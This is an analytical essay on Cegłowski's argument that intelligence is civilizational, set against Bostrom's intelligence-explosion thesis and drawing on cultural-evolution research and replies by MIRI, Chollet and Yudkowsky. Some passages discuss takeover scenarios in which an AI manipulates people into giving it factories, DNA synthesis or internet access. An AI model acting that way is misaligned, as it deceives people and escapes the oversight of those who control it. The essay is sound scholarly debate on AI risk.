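# Cegłowski's "argument from Gilligan's Island": is intelligence collective and civilizational?

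## What Cegłowski argued, and what the argument needs

The argument from Gilligan's Island is an objection to the fear that an artificial intelligence could make itself vastly smarter than people and then overpower them. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski (2016) made it in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk at the conference Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016. Cegłowski runs the bookmarking site Pinboard and was then known for talks attacking the technology industry. He claimed that people who fear such machines look for intelligence in single minds, when it lies in a whole civilization. He gave the point three short paragraphs. In June 2026, thoughtpeddler (2026) posted the talk to the forum Hacker News, and the blog Boing Boing summarised it in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*

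### The talk and its target

Cegłowski aimed the talk at *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. In an earlier essay, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) sketched how one might arise. An advanced machine that is easy to modify designs a smarter version of itself, which does the same, and each round takes less time than the last. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the very fast rise in capability it would drive is called an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's sketch, the explosion might take weeks or even hours and would quickly lead to new technologies, including molecular manufacturing, weapons of all kinds and self-copying space probes.

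Before attacking this picture, Cegłowski lists six premises that he thinks Bostrom needs. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible. The brain is ordinary matter, which electronics could in principle imitate. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Computers can still become smaller and faster. An artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics and could move into a redesigned version of itself without years of schooling. Whatever its other goals, it would want to improve itself repeatedly.

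All six premises concern minds and computers. None covers how a very intelligent program on a server would come to have factories or weapons. Other summaries of the book include a separate premise for this step. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, calls it "Superpower", the claim that an early superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on Earth under its control. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, Bostrom names six "superpowers", including technology research and economic productivity, and counts a skill as one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. The argument from Gilligan's Island is best read as an attack on the Superpower premise, although Cegłowski leaves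 it off his list.

Cegłowski sorts his objections into inside and outside arguments, and explains the difference with a story about a cult. Strangers in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. Someone taking the inside view asks how they know and weighs their answers. Someone taking the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and stays away even if their case seems irrefutable. Cegłowski's inside arguments dispute the substance of the case for AI risk, while his outside arguments concern what believing it does to people and their industry. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, counts eleven of each.

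Several of the inside arguments are about the limits of cleverness against other creatures. In Cegłowski's examples, Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and Australian troops with machine guns lost a war against emus. Other arguments concern motivation, software bugs, or how AI systems learned from data in 2016. The argument from Gilligan's Island comes last and is the only one about where technology comes from.

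### Two islands

*Gilligan's Island* was an American television comedy (1964–1967) about seven people shipwrecked on an uncharted Pacific island. One of them, the Professor, is a science teacher with several degrees. A running joke is that he can make nearly anything from coconuts and bamboo but cannot get the group home.

Cegłowski argues that "AI alarmism", his name for the fear of superintelligence, treats intelligence as a property of individual minds and overlooks that it is "distributed across our civilization and culture". His first example is the castaways on Gilligan's Island, who had one of the greatest minds of their time among them but could not raise their technological level far enough to build a boat, though the Professor once made a radio out of coconuts. He also claims that if Intel's greatest chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would take them centuries to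 start building microchips again.

The castaways are very weak evidence. The writers kept them on the island because the series needed them there, and most of their escape attempts fail because Gilligan, the first mate, blunders. The Intel case is a thought experiment, and Cegłowski gives no calculation to support the word "centuries". His claim is still easy to believe, because a chip factory needs extremely pure silicon, special gases, precision optics and steady electric power. Each of these comes from other factories with their own suppliers, and a few dozen stranded engineers would have to find food before they could start building any of them.

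The general charge fits some of what Bostrom wrote. He opened the 2009 essay by crediting humanity's dominance to "the unique ingenuity of our brains", and he called brain power arguably the chief limit on the pace of civilization. But in the same essay he also argues that scientific journals, peer review, patents, better communication and more people all raise humanity's joint capacity to solve problems. His 2014 book uses the term "collective superintelligence", which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* explains as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing one. So Bostrom did not overlook the collective side of intelligence. He disagrees with Cegłowski because he thinks brains produced social organization and accumulated knowledge, while Cegłowski argues that a brain cannot get far without them.

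### The missing conclusion

Cegłowski never states what follows from all this. After the chip designers he goes straight on to the outside arguments, and the audience has to carry the point over to AI for itself. Written out, the argument seems to need four steps:

1. Human technological power belongs to civilizations.
2. A mind cut off from a civilization cannot rebuild that power in a useful time.
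3. A new AI would be cut off in the relevant way.
4. So a new AI could not bootstrap technology alone.

To bootstrap, in this sense, is to build up advanced technology from simple beginnings without outside help.

The argument's first step requires a more modest claim than the one Cegłowski states. He writes that intelligence itself is spread across a civilization, but his examples are about technology. They also fit poorly with the bolder claim, since saying that the castaways had a great mind among them treats intelligence as something one person can have more of than another. A philosopher might still defend the idea that only societies are intelligent in the full sense, but Cegłowski's two desert-island examples do not establish it, and the argument does not need it. MIRI also reads him in the modest way, paraphrasing the point as one about "civilizational power".

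A delay of centuries would certainly be longer than a "useful time", but Cegłowski's argument does not need one that long. If an AI had to wait ten years for each new generation of chip factories, the part of the intelligence explosion that depends on better hardware could not happen in Bostrom's weeks or hours. An AI that improved only its own software would escape this limit, because it could keep using the chips it had. A slow rise in capability might also be dangerous. The argument is therefore strongest against a sudden intelligence explosion.

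The argument's weakest point is its comparison of an AI to a castaway. Both of Cegłowski's examples are about human beings whom an island cuts off from their civilization. An AI's makers would switch it on in a data centre, in a functioning economy, with a great deal of human writing available to it. Cegłowski gives no reason to think that such a machine would be in the Professor's position. The published replies concentrate on this gap, and MIRI calls the whole argument "reversed".

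The word "alone" in the conclusion also matters. In Cegłowski's own retelling of the disaster, the machine studies human emotions and persuades people to give it access to factories, synthesize custom DNA for it, or just connect it to the internet. A proof that no mind can bootstrap technology in isolation would not rule out that story. Cegłowski's objection to it is his cat argument, that even great intelligence may not give one creature a reliable way to get another to do what it wants. The argument from Gilligan's Island depends on this objection. If both arguments were sound, an AI would need people's help and could not count on getting it. Without the cat argument, we could conclude only that the AI would have to work through people.

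### Knowledge, cooperation and industry

Much of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the idea that intelligence is collective. The idea can refer to inherited knowledge, meaning the facts and techniques that earlier generations worked out. It can refer to cooperation, in which many minds work at the same time, divide a problem among themselves and catch one another's mistakes. Or it can refer to the industry (tools, materials, energy and suppliers) needed to build even the best design.

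Industry is the sense of intelligence that people most easily forget, since it is not mental. Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that people design and build new machines using a great stock of existing advanced tools, and that their own ingenuity is one part of the whole, though a part with many roles. Computer programs already make calculations and illustrations that no human could make, and designers in almost every technical field depend on them. Narrow superhuman abilities have therefore been helping to build better machines for some time, and Vinding observes that the result has been continued growth rather than an abrupt explosion. Vinding's example, taken from the writer Ramez Naam, is again Intel.

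Cegłowski's two islands test different parts of this. The Professor has plenty of general knowledge, and in the series he even brought many books on the boat trip. But he lacks able partners, since his companions are a millionaire and his wife, a film star, a farm girl, a ship's captain and Gilligan. He also lacks the craft of boat-building, which his degrees did not teach him. Building a boat does not require industry, since Pacific islanders crossed that ocean in canoes they built without metal tools. (A radio does require industry, but the scriptwriters gave him one.) The castaways' example is therefore about cooperation and the practical side of inherited knowledge.

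The chip designers, by contrast, remember their training and have one another, a team of the best people in the field who are used to working together. But they have lost industry, along with the know-how of the miners, chemists and machinists who keep it running. More intelligence or more chip designers would be of limited use to them.

So an answer to one example may not answer the other. An AI that started with all of humanity's books and could run as a thousand cooperating copies would be much better placed than the Professor. But without a factory, even a thousand copies that knew everything about chips would just be a larger team of stranded designers. MIRI's paraphrase, that a "single genius working alone can't do much", fits the television show well but not the Intel example, which involves a team.

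### Two claims to keep apart from it

Just before the argument from Gilligan's Island, Cegłowski makes what he calls the argument from childhood. The two are easy to confuse because both involve other people, but in the argument from childhood he disputes the premise that an artificial mind would mature on a computer's time scale. Human beings are born helpless and need years among other people before they can think well. An AI might be quicker, but events in the real world unfold over seconds or longer, and the first AI would have only humans to interact with, so it would have to grow up at a human pace. Cegłowski adds that among animals the developmental period lengthens as intelligence increases, and concludes that people might have to look after an infant AI for decades.

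The Professor and the Intel team, by contrast, are stuck even though they are adults whose minds have finished developing. An AI that learned everything in an afternoon would refute the argument from childhood, but it would still lack a chip factory.

Cegłowski leaves open the possibility of superhuman minds. When he goes through Bostrom's premises, he finds no reason to think that people are near the upper limit of intelligence. He says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a human being or sixty thousand times as smart, and nobody knows how to find out. He gives the example of the cheetah, which looks unbeatable for speed until someone builds a motorcycle. Evolution could reach the motorcycle only by first producing humans.

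That concession makes his task harder. If minds sixty thousand times as smart as ours are possible, his claim that a lone mind cannot rebuild technology has to hold for them too, but his island examples include only humans. Bostrom doubts the claim because of how humans compare with other animals. *Superintelligence 8* reports his view that a slightly larger set of mental faculties put humans in their dominant position, which suggests that a further gain could bring a similar advance. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted there, replied that the much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared had brought no such power. Whether a better brain would have saved the Professor depends on how much of their success humans owe to their brains and how much to what they learn from one another, a question on which psychologists and anthropologists have evidence.

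## How much of human ability comes from culture

The first of the four steps, that human technological power belongs to civilizations, is a claim about cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that grow over generations beyond what one person could invent. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, describe this growth as a ratchet because people add to what they inherit without losing it. Chimpanzees have traditions of tool use, and mothers sometimes teach their infants, but nobody has seen chimpanzees build up a technique beyond a handful of parts.

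The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that an individual human differs from other apes chiefly in skills for learning from and with others. The idea of the collective brain is about populations. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, treat a whole society as one system that stores, combines and improves ideas, and they argue that an innovation doesn't depend on a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. Both ideas may be true, but only the collective brain fits easily with Cegłowski's complaint about looking for intelligence in single minds, because the cultural intelligence hypothesis credits each person with a special talent for learning from others.

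### Toddlers, explorers and lost kayaks

Herrmann and colleagues tested the cultural intelligence hypothesis by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children, who were too young to read or to have gone to school (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, telling which of two amounts was larger or reaching something with a stick. The children and the chimpanzees got about 68% of these right, and the orangutans about 59%. Other tasks were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a way of opening a tube. The children scored about 74% on these, and both kinds of ape scored roughly half that. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

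The comparison is limited because two-year-olds have already spent two years in human company, and because the experiment did not measure adult reasoning. Adult humans plainly understand levers and containers better than adult chimpanzees do, but a result from children aged two and a half cannot show how much of that advantage comes from teaching and how much from further brain growth.

For adults, the evidence comes mostly from history. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) collects cases of explorers who failed in places where local people lived well. Its main case is the expedition of Sir John Franklin, who set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a select crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short, the men left on foot. Boyd, in *Culture*, reports that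 all 129 died, mostly from starvation and scurvy. The island is the heart of Netsilik Inuit territory, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 and sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds. He then sailed on through the passage.

Boyd and colleagues describe what the Netsilik taught, including how to make footwear in five layers, snow houses with entrance tunnels below floor level, and soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. To kill a seal in winter, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, probe the shape of the chamber with a curved piece of antler, hang a bit of down over the opening and stand still in the dark until the down moved. Without this teaching, a starving sailor would have had to invent most of these techniques at once.

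The comparison is imperfect, though. Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen's party numbered seven, so the same hunting grounds might not have supported Franklin's men even with good teachers. Lead from the tinned food may also have weakened them. Still, the case shows that education, equipment and two years of desperate effort did not make up for a lack of local knowledge.

A better-controlled case comes from the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, because the people and the place stayed the same. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the group, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Visitors in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and none of the usual three-pronged fishing spears. The Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou, and they caught few char even though the streams were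 full of them. They remembered that kayaks and bows existed but could not recreate them, so, like the Professor, they went without a boat, in their case for some forty years. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their numbers began to grow.

### Henrich's model of skill loss

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried to explain such losses without supposing that anyone had become less clever. His main case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Seven thousand years ago, one Tasmanian site had one bone tool for every three stone tools. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was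 one to fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which is evidence against a general decline in ability.

In the model, N people each have some level of a skill, such as making nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. A learner's most likely result falls short of that person's level by an amount α, and β measures how widely the learners' results spread around that result. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a few learners, through luck or a successful experiment, end up better than the person they copied.

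Two quantities then decide what happens. With this distribution, the best of N people stands on average β × ln N above the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. A learner who copies that person loses α − 0.577β on average (the 0.577 is a constant that comes with the Gumbel curve). Subtract the loss from the lead, and the change in average skill per generation is

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

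Skill grows when N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577) and decays when N is smaller. The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to learn. The table gives the change in skill per generation, in units of β, for an easy, a moderately hard and a hard skill.

| Number of learners | α/β = 2.5 | α/β = 5 | α/β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.02 | −2.48 | −5.48 |
| 30 | +1.48 | −1.02 | −4.02 |
| 1,000 | +4.98 | +2.48 | −0.52 |
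| 4,000 | +6.37 | +3.87 | +0.87 |
| Break-even size | about 7 | about 83 | about 1,670 |

Seven castaways would therefore lose a moderately hard skill at the same rate that a thousand people would improve it. The hardest skills need thousands of learners, so a population that shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000 can keep improving its clubs and scrapers while losing its nets and sewn boats. Henrich argues that this happened in Tasmania. He starts with an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants at European contact, excludes the children, and halves the rest because men and women learned different crafts. That leaves about 1,000 learners, or 800 without the elderly.

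The model fits Cegłowski's island of chip designers better than his island of castaways. It describes how a group keeps or loses a skill that someone already has, and over a few years the seven adult castaways would mostly keep what they knew. But Cegłowski gives the Intel team centuries. The thirty engineers would have to teach chip design, surely among the hardest skills there are, to children who had never seen a working chip, and those children would have to teach it to their own. The knowledge might be lost long before anyone built the first furnace.

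The result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone can tell who is best and has access to that person, and that all groups have the same mental abilities. Under these assumptions, only a group's size and the difficulty of the skill can make a difference. N is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be far larger than a village or far smaller than the population a census counts. The choice of a Gumbel curve matters less, since Henrich obtained the same pattern with another distribution.

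### Does population size explain the record?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made the sharpest attack in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They object to the rule that everyone copies the best person. In simulations where learners copy only a parent, or whatever most people do, the size of the group has no effect on skill. Where learners copy someone at random, it matters only within a certain range. They argue that studies of small-scale societies mostly find children learning from their parents. They also doubt that a group whose skill declines must fall back on simpler tools. Fishers who catch 90 fish a day in their nets instead of 100 might practise more, trade, store food or accept the smaller catch, especially if there are fewer people to feed.

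Henrich had already dealt with part of this in 2004. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p. Change becomes slower, but the break-even size stays the same unless p is zero. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), citing evidence that people learn first from their parents and then from anyone who visibly does better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. The reply seems right on this point, because a little copying of successful people is enough and it would be strange if people never did it. It does not answer the point about the fishers, who have ways to respond other than giving up their nets.

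The field data are mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. (Mark Collard is also the second author of the 2016 critique.) Among hunter-gatherers the link is weaker. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) cites a count by Collard and others in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the population-size hypothesis, and reports that the risk of running out of food predicts foragers' toolkits better. Henrich and his co-authors object that many of these tests used census figures for groups in close contact with their neighbours, when the theory concerns the number of people who share information. The objection is fair, but that number is hard to measure, which also makes the theory hard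 to refute.

Researchers can set group size directly in a laboratory. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own over repeated rounds and could learn from one another's attempts. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills. Group size can therefore affect whether skills survive and improve, but a short game with at most sixteen players cannot show what happened to Tasmania's population over eight thousand years.

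Later research has shifted from the size of groups to how their members are connected. Migliano and Vinicius report that a male chimpanzee may watch about 20 adult males use tools in a lifetime, compared with over 300 for a hunter-gatherer. Hunter-gatherer families move camp every 16 days on average, carrying ideas through a loose network of friends and in-laws. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) describes a model in which separate populations invent things on their own, and migrants set off further inventions by bringing the existing ones together.

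But more contact is not always better. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of a thousand agents choosing among rival techniques. A moderate preference for popular options did no harm, but a strong one stopped progress, because a better technique starts out rare and nobody picked it up. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues add a trade-off between depth and coordination. If each person can learn a fixed amount, a generalist who covers ten fields can learn only a tenth as much about each as a specialist in one. Specialists know more about their field but find it harder to work together. A small town needs a doctor who can treat most things, while a doctor in New York can spend a career on one part of the kidney because colleagues cover the rest.

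Vaesen and colleagues deny that population size explains the archaeological record. Even if they are right about Tasmania, one person would be no more likely to be able to reinvent the kayak. Step 1 requires only the weaker claim that advanced technology depends on knowledge that many people have developed and passed on.

### What individual reasoning adds

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual minds a larger role. In his account, which builds on work by John Tooby and others, humans occupy a "cognitive niche". They use mental models of cause and effect to devise traps or poisons suited to local conditions within one lifetime, whereas other animals adapt through evolution over many generations. Culture also matters in this account because one person's discovery can benefit thousands of others, but the discoveries come from reasoning.

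Boyd and colleagues reply with the Arctic cases and a theoretical argument. Suppose that copying only saves people the trouble of finding things out. Copiers then do better than discoverers and multiply, until so many people are copying one another's outdated habits that the advantage disappears. The population is then no better adapted than one in which nobody copies. Culture can raise a population's success only if it also improves the supply of good ideas. It might do so by letting people build on small improvements or combine the best features of several designs without knowing why any of them works. In Fiji, for example, food taboos lead pregnant women to avoid fish that can carry toxins, and women who follow the same taboos give quite different reasons for them.

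One of their own examples shows most clearly how reasoning and copying mix. Inuit hunters in West Greenland could not fire guns from their kayaks, because the boats veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter, Jens Reimer, began looking for a remedy. He first trailed a line behind the kayak, which failed. He then fixed a half-submerged plate to the stern in imitation of European ships' rudders, but the plate was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied him badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude rudders below the waterline. The hidden rudders turned out to work, and fifty years of small changes produced the modern keel. Luck and imitation explain much of this, but Reimer had also seen a problem, formed an idea of its cause and tried two solutions, one borrowed from a different kind of boat, so the story supports Pinker's view as much as it supports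 Boyd's.

A recent simulation suggests that culture needs fairly able individuals. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) simulates foragers that have to find out which mushrooms are safe to eat. Each species has up to six yes-or-no features, such as spots, and a hidden rule based on some of these features determines whether it is poisonous. The foragers differ in how many features they can take in at once. Some learn only by eating, while others also use their neighbours' guesses or copy what their neighbours do. Over ten thousand rounds, social learning spread most where the foragers' capacity was moderate relative to the difficulty of the environment. When capacity was very low, neighbours knew nothing worth copying, and when foragers could take in nearly every feature, they had little need to learn from others.

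The upper end of that curve, which suggests that a sufficiently able mind could do without culture, is limited evidence against step 1 because an able forager can solve the task alone in a lifetime. The rule never changes, and foragers don't build harder problems on top of the previous generation's solutions, as humans do. Taylor-Davies suggests that by making their world more complicated, humans keep their own capacity in the middle range, however clever they are. The lower end of the curve is more useful here because it shows that, up to a point, abler individuals make culture more valuable by giving one another better things to copy.

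Even the leading advocates of cultural explanations accept that individual intelligence matters. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, call individual and social learning complementary and give individual intelligence "a key role" in the growth of traditions. A new technique is at first so rare that hardly anyone can copy it, which means someone has to discover it and recognize its value. People of modest intelligence can then select and improve it over many generations, and get further than any single genius.

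Step 1 therefore holds for human beings in its modest form. No person, however gifted, has the technological power of a civilization or could rebuild it alone. But individual ability still matters. In Henrich's model, the population needed to sustain a skill depends exponentially on how badly people copy it. If better learners could halve α while β stayed the same, a skill with an α/β ratio of 5 would drop to 2.5, and the population needed to sustain it would fall from 83 to about seven, so there would be just enough castaways to keep it.

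The historical cases cannot show what a large difference in ability would do, because Franklin's sailors, the Netsilik and the Tasmanians all had human brains. Henrich assumes equal ability on purpose, to isolate the effect of population size. The nearest evidence for the effect of such a difference is the gap between humans and other apes, which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky appeals to. Chimpanzees raised in human households are exposed to human culture but learn very little of it.

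## Whether an AI would start without knowledge or partners

Unlike those chimpanzees, an AI can draw on human culture from the start, because its developers train it on human records. Matthew Gray relied partly on this difference when he called the argument "reversed" in his January 2017 reply to Cegłowski for MIRI.

Gray does not dispute that civilizations get their power by pooling intelligence and experience, but he claims that software can pool both more easily than people can. He pictures a data centre as an Einstein on every server, with several villages of them in a single rack, rather than one colossal Einstein. Adding another means copying a file instead of recruiting and schooling someone. The others can soon acquire whatever one of them learns, and all of them start with humanity's accumulated knowledge. Unlike the Professor, they would have able partners, and they would have far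 more knowledge to draw on than he did.

### What copying is worth

Henrich's formula gives a rough idea of how much exact copying would help. A copied file matches the original, so α, the average loss in copying, is zero, and skill then grows with any number of learners, even one. Such machines would not lose a skill the way the Polar Inuit lost kayak-building, as long as a copy of the file survived.

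Large numbers of learners help less than Gray's villages suggest. In the model, improvement comes from the spread in learners' results, β, and rises only with the logarithm of the number of learners. With α at zero, a thousand learners improve a skill by about 7.5β per generation and a million by about 14.4β, which is less than twice as fast. Identical copies may also try much the same thing when they meet the same problem. Copies of Einstein, for example, might all share his objections to quantum mechanics. This similarity would make β smaller than it is among people.

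In his answer to the argument from childhood, Gray also estimates how much experience a program could gain from medical records. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years has 100,000 consultations, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A program trained on one year of the service's data would therefore have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice. The arithmetic is right, but records leave out much of what a doctor learns in a consultation. Doctors write down only part of what they notice, and their notes cannot show how a patient would have fared on another treatment. Chip factories surely also depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use in practice but never write down.

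Gray's villages are an example of Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book also describes a kind that thinks like a human but much faster, and a kind that thinks better. He expected the collective kind to do best on problems that split into parts that different minds can solve and check separately. Cegłowski's complaint about single minds therefore works better against the disaster scenario he retells, in which one machine outwits everybody, than against Bostrom. But Bostrom's concept does not refute the claim about technology, because a collective of machines would still need factories and would still have to find out whatever human records leave out.

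### Chollet's stronger version

Ten months after Gray's reply, the AI researcher François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Cegłowski had not stated his conclusion, but Chollet drew one, arguing that only a civilization can build an AI smarter than a human, and that such an AI, like a single person, could not design anything smarter than itself.

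Chollet's evidence is about people. Children who grow up without human company never acquire language. A gifted person born ten thousand years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. People with extremely high IQs do not take over the world. He concludes that human intelligence is "largely externalized, contained not in our brain but in our civilization", and that people's environment is now the limit on what they can do. He adds that people have long used tools to design better tools, and that this has produced steady progress.

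*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, meaning what one person's mind can do, from "techne", a broader problem-solving skill that includes the use of tools. In those terms, Chollet's ancestor and a modern engineer could be equally intelligent, but the engineer would have vastly more techne.

Yudkowsky replied the following month in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that human brains are nearly identical, so the small differences between people cannot show what a much larger difference would do. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it doesn't follow that humans can't reach the Moon. As for the children, he argues that a species whose young always grow up in company will evolve brains that rely on it, just as the visual cortex relies on light in infancy. This reliance doesn't show how much information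 a mind must get from others, or that engineers couldn't build one that needs less. Some experience is certainly necessary, but he sees no reason why it should take three decades rather than three days.

The chimpanzee comparison defeats Chollet's inference from high IQs. It is less effective against the claim about culture, because humans had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket. Better brains let humans accumulate knowledge, but doing so took a very long time.

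Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano later debated how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, and readers of that debate argued over whether a machine would have to wait as long. One reader accepted Henrich's view that humans dominate because of cumulative culture, and thought such culture begins only once. This reader argued that humans could build a separate civilization because no other animal had one. An AI that absorbed culture slightly better than people do would find a civilization already there and join its economy as one more input, like a brilliant professor or a worker whom employers can copy.

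Another reader replied that the limits on how much knowledge humans accumulate are mostly biological. People learn less easily as they age, need sleep, cannot duplicate themselves, and die, which forces them to specialize. The reader argued that an AI would have none of these limits and would also have an industrial civilization to learn from, which humans never had.

The two readers disagree less than they seem to. The first describes an AI that is slightly better than people, and the second gives reasons to think it would not stay that way for long. A million tireless copies of the AI would still be part of the human economy as long as they needed its factories, but they would be a very large part of it.

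### What the game of Go can show

Yudkowsky also looked for cases in which a single agent outdid a civilization. One is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its win is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can get much further alone than humanity has got together, so Chollet needs to explain why designing AI is different from playing chess.

His main example is Go, a board game that people have studied for well over a thousand years. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played against itself. Within three days it was far better than any human. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reports that no human has ever had an Elo rating above 3,900 and that AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, a figure that comes from a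 longer training run. Elo ratings predict match results, and with a gap that size the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600.

Step 2 is the claim that a mind cut off from civilization cannot rebuild its technology in a useful time. AlphaGo Zero comes closer to testing this than any system trained on human text. People designed its learning method and supplied the computers, but the program was given no knowledge of how to play Go well. It still recreated and surpassed skills that people had taken centuries to develop. So isolation does not always prevent a learner from catching up with a culture.

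Go is an unusually favourable case, though. The program contained the complete rules, could easily play millions of games, and could always determine who had won. Nobody has a complete set of rules for making chips. An advanced chip takes around three months and hundreds of steps to make, and when a batch fails, engineers have to work out which step went wrong. An isolated learner could not practise this inside a computer without an accurate simulation of the factory, and building that simulation would require the knowledge it lacks.

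Yudkowsky doubts that a sharp line separates Go from the problems humans solve, and remarks that civilization also taught itself, since it had no aliens to learn from. But civilization learned from the physical world, and had to wait for harvests and furnaces. Mathematics and much of programming are closer to Go, because a computer can check the result. AI research is somewhere in between, since its experiments run on computers but can still be slow and expensive. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up by only a factor of fifty, which would still be extremely fast.

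Go programs that taught themselves without human games settled on much the same openings as people had. Beheim examined 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024 and measured how much the mix of opening moves changed from each period to the next. The change jumped in 2018, two years after Lee Sedol's defeat, and then fell back to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared.

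Beheim takes this as evidence that centuries of collective problem-solving had worked well. But the measure is coarse because it mainly covers each player's first move. Beheim cites other research that found more new moves and better play between 2018 and 2021, when players were studying with AI. Most likely, human culture had got the first moves about right but was much weaker in the rest of the game.

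Yudkowsky's last example is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in a forum, guided by four chess masters. Kasparov won, and Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently because speech carries so little information between them. The game is a fair test of cooperation, at least of the kind in which a crowd votes on every move, but it doesn't test isolation, because Kasparov had spent his life studying other people's games and had as much inherited knowledge as anyone on the other side.

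### An explosion made of many minds

Cegłowski doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, partly because he thinks intelligence is collective. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who belong to a research team at Google, start from the same premise in their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), but they expect an explosion. They say the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, and argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of joining minds together. Their examples are larger groups of primates, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the whole economy.

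In their view, AI continues this series because language models learn from the written record of human exchanges. The next leap would come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent with a hard problem can make copies of itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results.

Their main experimental evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas wrote with Junsol Kim and two other colleagues. Kim and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning often reads like a debate, with questions, objections and agreement between different points of view. To find out whether the debate helps, the researchers prompted and strengthened it, and they conclude that it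 accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made models more conversational.

Evans and colleagues conclude that good reasoning is a social process even inside a single mind. But all the voices in the debate come from one model, and a careful person also questions their own ideas when alone. If one model can supply its own critics, a solitary AI would be less handicapped than a solitary human, which is a point against Cegłowski. Before this training, the models had already been trained on a great many human arguments, so they may have learned the habit of questioning their own ideas from people.

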